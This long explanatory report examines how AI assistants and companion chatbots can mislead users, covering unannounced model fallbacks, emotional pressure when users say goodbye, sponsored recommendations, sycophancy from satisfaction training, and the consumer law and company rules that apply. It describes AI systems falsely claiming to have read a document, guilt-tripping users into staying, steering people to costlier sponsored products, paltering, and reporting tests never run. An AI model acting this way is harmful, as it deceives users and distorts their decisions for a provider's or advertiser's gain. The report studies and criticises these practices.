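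A notice about a fallback has to appear with the affected answer, before the user acts on it. A sentence in a system card or a standing warning that the assistant may sometimes use another model isn't enough. But not every technical substitution should interrupt the user. If a search fails once and succeeds on the second attempt, the answer is no worse. A product can keep such details one click away and reserve prominent notices for fallbacks that could change what someone does.

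Many people use Claude through another company's product, and that company may never pass the notice on. When safeguards block a software request to Fable 5, the default response has status code 200, which normally means success on the web, and a separate field gives the reason it stopped. A program that checks only the status code could treat a refusal as a completed answer. If the developer turns on automatic fallback, the response records the switch, but the developer still has to display it. An insurance company could receive an accurate record that Opus had answered but show its customer only "I checked your policy".

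## Who benefits when users are misled

A hidden fallback can spare the user an interruption and save the provider money. The economists Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy sort lies by who gains and who loses compared with hearing the truth, and *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* reviews experiments on their categories. Economists use "Pareto" to describe a change that benefits people without making anyone worse off. The next table applies the categories to assistants, with the provider in the liar's place.

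| | User gains | User loses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider gains | Pareto white lie: during a fault, an unannounced backup model supplies dinner ideas | Selfish black lie: the assistant presents a paid recommendation as its own best pick |
| Provider loses | Altruistic white lie: the provider quietly moves a distressed user to a safer model that costs more to run | Spiteful black lie: an agent reports tests it never ran, the program fails and the user cancels |

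The word "spiteful" doesn't fit the last case well, since nobody wanted that result, but the scheme is based only on payoffs. The same behaviour can fall into different cells for different users. An unannounced backup model helps someone choosing dinner, but the traveller may lose her voucher because of it. People also care about more than payoffs. Most of the experiments in the review found some reluctance to tell even Pareto white lies.

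### When people accept being deceived

Who benefits from a lie strongly affects how people judge it. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) found that people considered those who lied to help someone more moral than those who were honest. In Wharton's *Is Every Sin a Lie Maybe Not* (2014), Emma Levine says that when people ask others not to lie, "what they really mean is, 'Don't be really selfish.'"

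Levine's later paper, *Community standards of deception* (2022), found that people accept deception, and even want it, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. Harm counts as unnecessary if the truth would hurt the person now and they could do little with it and learn little from it. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which a manager knows that an employee will soon lose their job, and the employee drops in on a Friday to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie, but 52% did when the employee was getting married the next day.

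Most participants approved of lying to people who were emotionally fragile, close to death or likely to be confused by the truth. They also approved of lies that helped someone save face in public or concentrate on something important. They approved, too, of lies about trivial or subjective matters and about things the person couldn't control. A majority endorsed deception that prevented unnecessary harm, whether they imagined telling the lie, hearing it or judging it as an outsider.

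One participant wanted friends to be honest about an outfit at home, where there was time to change, but not once they were all at the bar. The traveller also still has time, since she can act on news of a failed search until Friday. The news would hardly upset her, so hiding the failure is hard to defend by Levine's standard.

The standard is hard for a provider to apply, though. The manager knows about the wedding, but an assistant often can't tell what a user could still do with the truth. Even in the wedding case, 48% of participants did not endorse the lie.

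### Keeping people in the conversation

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or partners. They make money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, so they usually gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and looked for emotional pressure to stay.

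They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4%. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or 8% of all replies from these five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

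De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a prewritten goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar reply from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
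|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, although these averages give nearly 16 times as many messages. Time spent rose about sixfold. People who saw the hint stayed because they were curious. In a follow-up with 1,160 Americans, the hint made people more curious than a neutral farewell did, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more. In 75.4% of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

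The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. The neutral farewell closed the conversation, whereas the other replies gave people something to respond to. A harmless question might have drawn extra messages too, but no group received one. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may not have needed to leave.

The last column of the table is more worrying than the 14-fold figure. The clingy and coercive replies made people want to quit, so a company that used them could lose money. The hint kept people longest and carried no detectable penalty. A company that tested several replies and kept whichever led to the most chatting and the fewest cancellations would end up with the hint.

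### Cheaper answers and paid upgrades

Longer use can hurt a provider that charges a flat fee, because every extra answer adds to its computing costs. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 1,000 messages, and an answer costs the provider one cent from a strong model and a fifth of a cent from a weak one (these figures are invented). Using only the strong model would cost $10. Sending half the messages to the weak model would cut that to $6, and if subscribers couldn't tell, few would cancel. A company can therefore be tempted to downgrade answers without telling users, even if it has no interest in keeping people talking. But users lose nothing if the weak model handles only easy questions, and they may benefit from lower prices or faster replies.

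Providers can also use a limited free version to sell subscriptions. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes a Replika user who received blurred "romantic selfies" and found out that they required the paid version only when trying to open them. The report also criticises ChatGPT for counting down the messages that free users have left with its better model. This seems much less objectionable, because an accurate countdown, though it may be annoying, lets people learn of the limit before they reach it.

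### Advertising in a conversation

Advertising gives someone outside the conversation a stake in what the user decides. ChatGPT's advertising platform launched in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August, it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported on 21 October that the platform reached 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, explains that a language model uses several messages to infer what the user wants, and the system then runs an auction for the ad placement. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents". Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* says that someone who clicks an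 advertisement can start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent.

These announcements describe placements that people can click. Several experiments have tested advertising that is harder to spot, where the assistant promotes a product in its own words. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 Americans used a copy of ChatGPT for about half an hour. One group got ordinary answers, a second got answers that mentioned products matching the person's interests, and a third got similar answers with a "Sponsored" link underneath. Most people who received advertisements noticed the products but did not necessarily recognise them as advertising. Only four of the 58 people with the "Sponsored" link clicked it. Some of the others may still have read the label, since it reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to follow its suggestions.

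*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested how often people choose sponsored products, in two studies with 2,012 participants and five leading models. When sponsored products appeared prominently in ordinary search results, 22.4% of people picked one. The share was 26.8% when a chatbot merely listed sponsored products first. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was told to promote them, and most people did not realise what was happening. Placing an advertisement inside a chat therefore made little difference on its own, and most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote.

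Models seem to promote products in this way quite readily. In an earlier study, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the company deploying them gently encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up, tested prompts that users could write to protect themselves. The best of these cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, asking for a table is enough, presumably because it puts the two prices side by side, but users who trust the recommendation have no reason to ask for one.

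A notice about the chatbot's aims may help people who suspect nothing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this in Britain in July 2026 with a chatbot designed to change people's opinions on selected issues. Disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. This is more encouraging than the earlier warnings about flattery, which lowered people's trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. The result may not apply to shopping, but it suggests that a label should disclose what the chatbot is trying to get people to do, not just that its output is AI-generated.

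### Ratings that reward misleading answers

A provider can also gain from misleading answers because users and paid raters rate them highly. High ratings help sell the product, and if the company uses them in preference training, they also shape its next model. Earlier experiments showed that people prefer flattering answers and that raters dislike expressions of doubt. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training for satisfaction makes a model behave as though it cared less about the truth.

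The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. To measure this, the researchers compare the probability a model assigns to a statement with whether it then claims the statement is true:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

BI is the "Bullshit Index" and r is the correlation between the model's probabilities and its claims. The average probability is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

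Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others 0.1. If it claims that only the first five are true, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims that four of the unlikely ones are true, μ₁ is 0.54, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and q is 0.9, so r is about 0.33 and the index is 0.67. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it rated likely would also score 0, because lying consistently requires keeping track of the truth.

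Liang and colleagues applied this to shopping assistants built on two small Llama models. The customer saw only the prices and asked about a feature, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. After preference training for customer satisfaction, the index rose by 0.285. The next table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
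|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is closest to the insurance reply. The researchers' measurements of the models' internal probabilities suggest that training weakened the connection between those probabilities and the models' claims, without confusing the models about the facts.

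Customers' ratings rose after training, even as the answers served them worse. Top ratings rose by 48%, to more than 80% of answers, while paltering rose by 57.8%. Paltering also became more harmful, lowering the value of the customer's eventual choice by 0.89 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.49 before training.

These numbers are weak evidence of how large the problem is in today's assistants. The models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction in a setting where the truth was often disappointing. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language the study tracked rose by only about 8% to 10%. In the same study, all four kinds also became more common, even without further training, when models were prompted to serve a company's interests as well as the user's. This result is relevant to advertising.

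### A catalogue of chatbot dark patterns

Joshi and colleagues cover these routes and several others. They went through existing lists of dark patterns, kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | Example | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta AI promises to keep a secret, although staff may read chats | Collect only necessary data; ask before using it for training |
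| Informationally misleading design | A chatbot implies that it is a licensed therapist | No separate set |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Replika rewards people for logging in every day | Let conversations end; show people how much they use the product |
| False social and emotional connection | A chatbot discusses a film it "watched" | Let people turn off simulated emotion; never use guilt when they leave |
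| Incentivized and coercive monetization | A product recommendation has no clear label showing that it is sponsored | Label paid content; explain what each price tier leaves out |

The catalogue describes patterns that could occur but doesn't measure how common they are. The report acknowledges that it has no evidence of companies aiming advertisements at users in vulnerable moments, or charging people to keep a chatbot's memories of them. A pattern doesn't have to be intentional to be included, since it can emerge from a model's training. The report also accepts that some users want features such as role-play.

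A few of the examples are unconvincing. The report lists ChatGPT's offer to help interpret a user's lab results under "Safety Blackmail", even though ChatGPT advised leaving out names and ID numbers. Most people worried about a lab result would probably welcome the offer. The recommendations include public benchmarks of sycophancy but don't specifically address invented facts or selective framing, both of which the report lists as dark patterns.

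In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Luria said that the incentives behind older dark patterns "haven't changed, so neither have the patterns themselves." The companion apps partly support this, since the one app with no premium extras was also the one that let people leave without emotional pressure. But Chai and PolyBuzz both carried advertisements and sold upgrades, and Chai used emotional pressure less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz, so companies with the same incentive evidently still have a good deal of choice.

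### What users and other people gain

Users gain too, because hiding a harmless substitution saves them effort and a gentle answer can spare them distress. One of Levine's participants would rather hear that a beloved dog had died peacefully in its sleep than that a negligent driver had killed it. An assistant can often provide this kind of comfort honestly by not volunteering painful details, rather than by inventing a peaceful death.

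Advertising helps people who can't or won't pay, and OpenAI presents it as a way to keep a free version of ChatGPT available. This benefit comes from the advertisements rather than from users mistaking them for advice, so the fair comparison is with a free version that labels them clearly. But clear labels may bring in less money, because people followed labelled suggestions less readily. If so, some of the free service would depend on users not noticing which suggestions were paid for.

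Erat and Gneezy's table leaves out anyone outside the conversation. A safeguard that secretly weakened answers about biological weapons could protect the public while leaving the person asking worse off, and many people would accept that. Deception can also harm outsiders. When a chatbot assures someone that they were right in a quarrel, the other person may never get an apology, and when it recommends a sponsored flight at twice the price, the cheaper airline loses a customer.

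### Why neither satisfaction nor profit settles it

As with the TurboTax animation, users may be satisfied because they believe something false. Ratings of an assistant's answers have a further weakness, because people usually give them before they know how things turned out. Customers in Liang and colleagues' study were happier with assistants that led them to worse choices. The traveller would probably have given her reply five stars on the day she read it. She would change her mind if the insurer later refused her claim, but if it paid, she would stay satisfied and never learn that the assistant had guessed.

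Behaviour is no more reliable as evidence. The people who stayed after the hint sent more messages, which a company could report as engagement, but they did not expect to enjoy themselves more. Later outcomes would be better evidence, such as whether the shopper got the feature they had asked for, or whether the person who stayed to chat was glad they had.

A provider's profit is equally weak evidence of manipulation, since companies also earn money from accurate answers and from benevolent deceptions. Misleading people isn't always profitable either, as the companion apps' clingier replies show. A more informative test is whether the profit depends on the false belief. The provider would keep most of what it gains from a good dinner suggestion if users knew which model had written it. A shop that pays for a secret recommendation would probably lose some sales if customers knew about the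 payment.

The largest gain can go to someone who had no part in the deception. If the policy turns out not to cover the traveller, the airline saves the $400 voucher she turned down, while the provider gains only a customer who was happy for a few days.

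## What law and company rules prohibit

Under American consumer law, a company can be liable for misleading its customers even if it gained little and meant no harm. European law also covers some unintended deception, but each of its main rules applies only to certain decisions, harms or services. Anthropic and OpenAI have written stricter honesty rules for their own models.

### The American test for deception

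Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983), the agency that enforces the act, set out the test for deception that it still uses:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

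The FTC can establish deception without showing that anyone was actually deceived. It treats an omission as deceptive if it leaves a claim, or a reasonable expectation, misleading, but not merely because consumers would have benefited from the information. This test is close to the distinction between a helpful abstraction and deception. The FTC also judges the overall impression, or in one court's words "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so a provider can't defend paltering by showing that each sentence was true.

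The FTC can treat a claim as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people understand it correctly. A company isn't responsible for unreasonable misreadings, and the FTC's example is someone who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It would presumably judge an app marketed to lonely people the same way.

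Disclaimers often don't correct a false claim. Listerine's maker admitted that its mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds, but promised fewer of them. The FTC held that the admission did not correct the false message that Listerine prevents colds. A standing notice that an assistant "can make mistakes" probably wouldn't correct a false statement like "I checked your policy" either.

The FTC presumes that express claims and information about a product's central characteristics are material. It also takes consumers' preferences as given, so people who chose GPT-4o for its warmth would not have to prove that it gave better answers than the model that secretly replaced it. The affected decision does not have to be a purchase. The FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters, which matter to people who already own the car. This matters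 for assistants because most of the decisions they influence come after the user has signed up.

The FTC is more hesitant to bring deception cases over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate, since their sellers want repeat customers. AI assistants are cheap and used every day, but users often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so this reasoning gives the companies that sell them little protection.

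### From subscription traps to AI products

In the FTC's best-known recent case about interface design, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle allegations about Prime, its subscription service. Of that, $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people. The FTC alleged that Amazon had used confusing screens to enroll millions of people without their consent and had deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon must now offer a clear button for declining Prime, and can no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must also let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up.

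According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), neither Amazon nor the two executives in the case admitted guilt. The settlement sets no binding precedent for other designs, but the $2.5 billion sum gives any company that sells subscriptions through a chatbot a reason to avoid similar tricks.

The FTC also pursues false claims about AI products. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

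The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots is at a much earlier stage. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their products' effects on children and teenagers. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, so they do not prohibit anything. The agency does not seem to have published any findings.

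### The proposed rule on hidden steering

The FTC's most direct attempt to apply the 1983 test to chatbots' answers is its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it proposed in July. As the law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning, companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems, so users reasonably expect accurate answers unless someone tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal without saying so is therefore probably deceiving users.

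According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), hallucinations would not by themselves break the law under the proposed policy, but overstating how rarely they happen could. The FTC accepts that assistants must balance accuracy with brevity and clarity. Companies could steer answers if they disclosed it, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and more surprising practices would require more prominent notice. The company's motive would make no difference.

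The proposal has a political purpose. The FTC presented it as a response to "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", and argues that federal law overrides state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, where they require companies to distort answers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw it. The EFF (2026) argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the government decide which answers are accurate enough, exceeds the FTC's authority, and is so vague that officials could easily put improper pressure on AI developers.

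The free-speech objection is strong when people dispute the facts, as they often do in politics. It is much weaker against a claim such as "I checked your policy", because its truth depends only on what the provider's software did. A narrower rule covering only how a product worked, which model answered and who paid for a recommendation would avoid most of the difficulty. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

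The FTC already has a narrower policy that covers paid recommendations. It applies the agency's 1983 test for deception to advertising whose format misleads people about what it is (FTC, 2016). A chatbot that presented a sponsored flight as its own impartial choice would likely fall under this policy.

### The European Union's rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative or deceptive AI systems. The main ban has four conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to make a decision that person would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A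 separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The act is somewhat unclear about intention. The technique must be purposeful, but its effect on behaviour need not be, and according to the preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. A companion app designed to make users feel guilty about leaving might therefore be covered even if its makers meant no harm. The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban, since most misleading answers waste only time or modest amounts of money.

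The duty to disclose AI in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, does not depend on whether anyone is harmed. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must give the notice by the first interaction. But a "lawyer" chatbot could display the notice, then claim a degree from an invented law school when a client asks about its qualifications, without breaking this particular duty.

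The Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns, Article 25, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and distributes it to the public, so a private conversation with an assistant doesn't obviously fit. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU data-protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers.

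That directive, adopted in 2005, is probably the most useful European rule for ordinary cases. A practice is misleading if it either contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct", and is also likely to cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Leaving out information that the consumer needs to make such a decision can also be misleading. Some practices are illegal without any proof of their effect, including falsely claiming that an offer is about to end and showing paid search results without a clear label.

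In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the cable company UPC had told a Hungarian subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the error was unintentional and affected only one person.

The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act does not yet impose any duties.

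### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly disclose that it is AI. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

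People injured by a violation can sue for damages, which the FTC Act does not allow. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) notes that they need not wait for a regulator to act, and also lists companion-chatbot laws in New York and Connecticut. New York's law requires regular reminders for adults as well as children.

These reminders address the belief that the chatbot is human, but the experiments on warning labels suggest that they won't do much about flattery.

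States can also use their general consumer laws. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states have investigated Character.AI, some of whose characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. The investigation found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Another California law, AB 489, forbids AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

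### How the insurance reply would fare

The traveller's case shows how far these tests can diverge.

| Rule | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | The FTC rarely has reason to pursue a single reply | Deceptive |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No purposeful technique; losing a $400 voucher may not be significant harm | Not prohibited |
| AI Act, Article 50 | She knew she was using AI | No breach |
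| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A private chat is probably not an online platform | Does not apply |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Her decision was not about the provider's own product | Uncertain |

Under the American test, "I checked your policy" is an express false claim about what the product did. A reasonable person would believe it, and it affected how the user used the answer. It doesn't matter whether the policy turns out to cover her, or that nobody meant to mislead her. "You're covered", taken alone, looks more like an ordinary error, which the FTC's proposal would not prohibit. The agency would be much more likely to act if it found thousands of such replies.

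The European directive also covers unintended falsehoods, but its definition of a transactional decision is narrower than the FTC's idea of conduct regarding a product. Such decisions include buying, paying for or keeping a product, and exercising a contractual right related to it. The traveller was deciding about an airline's voucher and an insurer's policy, and the assistant's provider sold neither. A court might connect the falsehood to a transactional decision if she kept paying for the assistant because she believed it read her files. The case would be much easier if the insurer had supplied the assistant, since the false statement would have concerned her rights under the insurer's own contract, much like UPC's mistake about the bill.

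### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their models

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, and OpenAI's Model Spec does the same for its models. Both companies revise these documents. The next table compares the January 2026 constitution with the December 2025 Model Spec.

| Issue | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
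| White lies | Ruled out by name | Fall under a default rule against misleading users; a separate rule forbids flattery |
| Misleading framing | No false impressions through true statements or selective framing | No deliberate withholding of facts that would materially change the user's understanding |
| Personas | A business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being AI to someone who sincerely asks | A developer can assign an AI persona; a user can ask the model to play a human |
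| Undisclosed instructions | Claude can keep them confidential but not lie about them | The model can keep them confidential but not lie about them |
| Weaker answers | Claude must not pass off a watered-down answer as its best | The model should be open about falling short, though it need not explain why |

The companies differ most on exceptions. OpenAI treats honesty as a default that explicit instructions can change, for example when a user sets up a role-play. The model isn't supposed to infer permission to lie from a developer's general aims. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like one of Claude's absolute limits, though it is not one. It exempts role-play that the user has set up, reasoning that nobody is sincerely asserting anything.

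Both sets of rules are in some ways stricter than the law. A white lie about a user's poem would rarely be material to a purchase, but the constitution forbids it anyway. The constitution is also stricter than many people's own morals, judging by Levine's experiments. Anthropic reasons that people will need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more influential. Claude can still be kind by choosing what to emphasise, as long as the result isn't misleading.

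A rule for a model is only a goal, however, and Anthropic's own persona tests showed that models don't always meet it. The rules also cover only the model, not the rest of the product. Adding "I checked your policy" to the traveller's reply would have broken either company's rules if the model had written it, but not if the provider's interface had printed it from a template.

The original Claude Fable 5 safeguard exposed this gap. Claude would have broken the constitution by deliberately holding back on AI-development requests while appearing to try its best. But Anthropic planned to alter the request or adjust the model, so a weakened Claude could have tried its best without pretending anything. The user would have had the same false belief either way, and it seems wrong for a company to do secretly what it forbids its model to do. The safeguard would also have been risky under the FTC's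 1983 test, because paying customers would reasonably have expected Fable 5's full effort and the system card was hardly a prominent notice. The visible switch to Opus 4.8 avoids both problems.

### What the law leaves out

Suppose a chatbot tells someone they were "absolutely right" in a quarrel with their sister, and the person decides not to apologise. The European directive almost certainly doesn't apply, because the decision the flattery affected wasn't about a product. Article 5 of the AI Act would require significant harm, and Article 50 would require only a notice that the adviser was software.

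The FTC might have a slightly stronger case. It generally leaves opinions alone if consumers understand their source and limitations, but not if the speaker misrepresents the basis for the opinion. A company that advertised an "objective" adviser after training it to please people could be misleading customers. The case would rest on the advertisement, though, so a company that made no such claim would be harder to pursue. The FTC's 2016 policy on misleading advertisements covers only commercial speech, and a court might well decide that advice about a sister doesn't qualify.

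Answers that leave out uncertainty are just as hard to regulate. The FTC holds that an advertiser who makes an objective claim usually implies that it has some basis for the claim. An assistant's confident answer creates a similar impression, but the doctrine covers sellers' claims about their goods, and an answer about history or medicine usually isn't selling anything. Unless a confident tone affects a purchase or causes serious harm, the clearest rules against unwarranted confidence are those that companies have written for their own models, and companies can change those rules at any time.

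## Tests for telling helpful abstraction from manipulation

Five tests can help a provider find out whether its assistant misleads people, even before a law requires it to check. Each test draws on existing research or design advice, but the combination is proposed here, and nobody has tried all five together.

| Test | Question | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What do users think happened, and are they right? | Research on mental models and on deceptive dialogue | Asking can create the belief |
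| Materiality | Do people decide differently when they know? | Consumer law and randomised experiments | Some influence works even on people who know about it |
| Endorsement | Do users accept the design once they understand it? | Adar's rule that users should prefer the deceptive version if asked | Answers depend on how things turned out |
| Alternative | Would an equally simple honest version do the job? | Adar's rule that designers should prefer an honest solution | The tester can pick a poor alternative |
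| Incentive | Does the design follow the provider's gain when the user's gain points the other way? | Research on why companies use dark patterns | Outsiders rarely see the company's records |

Suppose the provider of the traveller's assistant recruits people who face the same choice she does, between a $400 voucher and a possible $1,000 claim, and lets them use the assistant while the document search is failing. All the test results in this example are invented.

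### What users think happened

In the belief test, the provider asks people how the assistant reached its answer and compares their replies with the software's records. An open question should come first, because a question like "Did it read your policy?" could suggest an answer to someone who had never thought about it. Eslami's study of Facebook users was this kind of test.

Of 200 people who see the original reply, 170 (85%) think the assistant read their policy. Of another 200 who see an honest reply, 20 (10%) think so, perhaps because they skimmed it. The original wording therefore increases the share of people who are mistaken by about 75 percentage points.

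Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turn the same idea into a formula. Their "belief misalignment" measures how far a conversation moves a listener away from the truth:

R = (1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ(n)| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ(0)|), summed over the facts i

Here φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false. The listener assigns that fact probability bᵢ(0) before the conversation and bᵢ(n) after the speaker's n messages. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

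The insurance reply raises the traveller's confidence in two claims from 50% to 95%. The first is that the assistant read the policy, and the second is that the policy covers a parent's illness. The assistant did not read the policy, so the first φ is 0. If the policy covers a parent's illness, the second φ is 1. Her total error is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 before the reply and 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 after it, so R is 0. She is now almost certain that the assistant read the policy, which is false, but her belief about the cover has become more accurate by the same amount, and the two changes offset each other in R. If the policy did not cover her, her total error would rise to 1.9 and R would be 0.9. A provider should therefore score beliefs about the answer separately from beliefs about how the assistant produced it. For her belief about how the assistant produced the answer, R is 0.45 whether or not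 the policy covers her.

Abdulhai and colleagues had language models play roles such as a house seller and a charity worker, then asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Belief misalignment, the gap between what the listener believes and what is true, matched these ratings better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79. A count of false statements had a correlation of 0.61, probably because it misses paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. But another language model estimated what the listener believed, so the study did not measure any person's beliefs.

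The measure can also serve as a training target. A small Llama model that the researchers trained to score low on it reached 0.11, compared with 0.49 for Meta's instruction-trained version. Its average task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. A model trained this way might learn to satisfy the simulated listener without becoming clearer to people, so a provider would still have to ask real users.

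### Whether the truth changes what they do

The materiality test measures whether a false claim affects a consumer's conduct, whereas the FTC asks whether it is *likely* to. The provider randomly assigns people to a group that learns the truth or a group that doesn't, and records what they do next. A third group should receive an irrelevant notice, since any notice may make people more careful.

| Version of the reply | Opened their policy before deciding |
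|---|---|
| "I checked your policy" | 30% |
| The same, with a notice about the software version | 35% |
| "I couldn't open your policy" | 75% |

With 200 people in each group, the honest sentence raises the share who check by about 40 percentage points more than the irrelevant notice does, plus or minus about nine. If the chance of cover is 60%, as in the earlier calculation, reading the policy is worth $160 to someone who would otherwise refuse the voucher, so the false sentence costs the average user about $64 (0.40 × $160). If the vouchers were real, the provider would also have to tell everyone the truth before Friday.

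Warnings about manipulation can change people's decisions even when people show no sign of having recognised it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with an assistant scripted to use dark patterns such as flattery and brand promotion. A separate program, shown as a cartoon dog, warned some participants whenever it detected one of these patterns. The warnings cut how often people followed the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warned group did not flag significantly more than the others.

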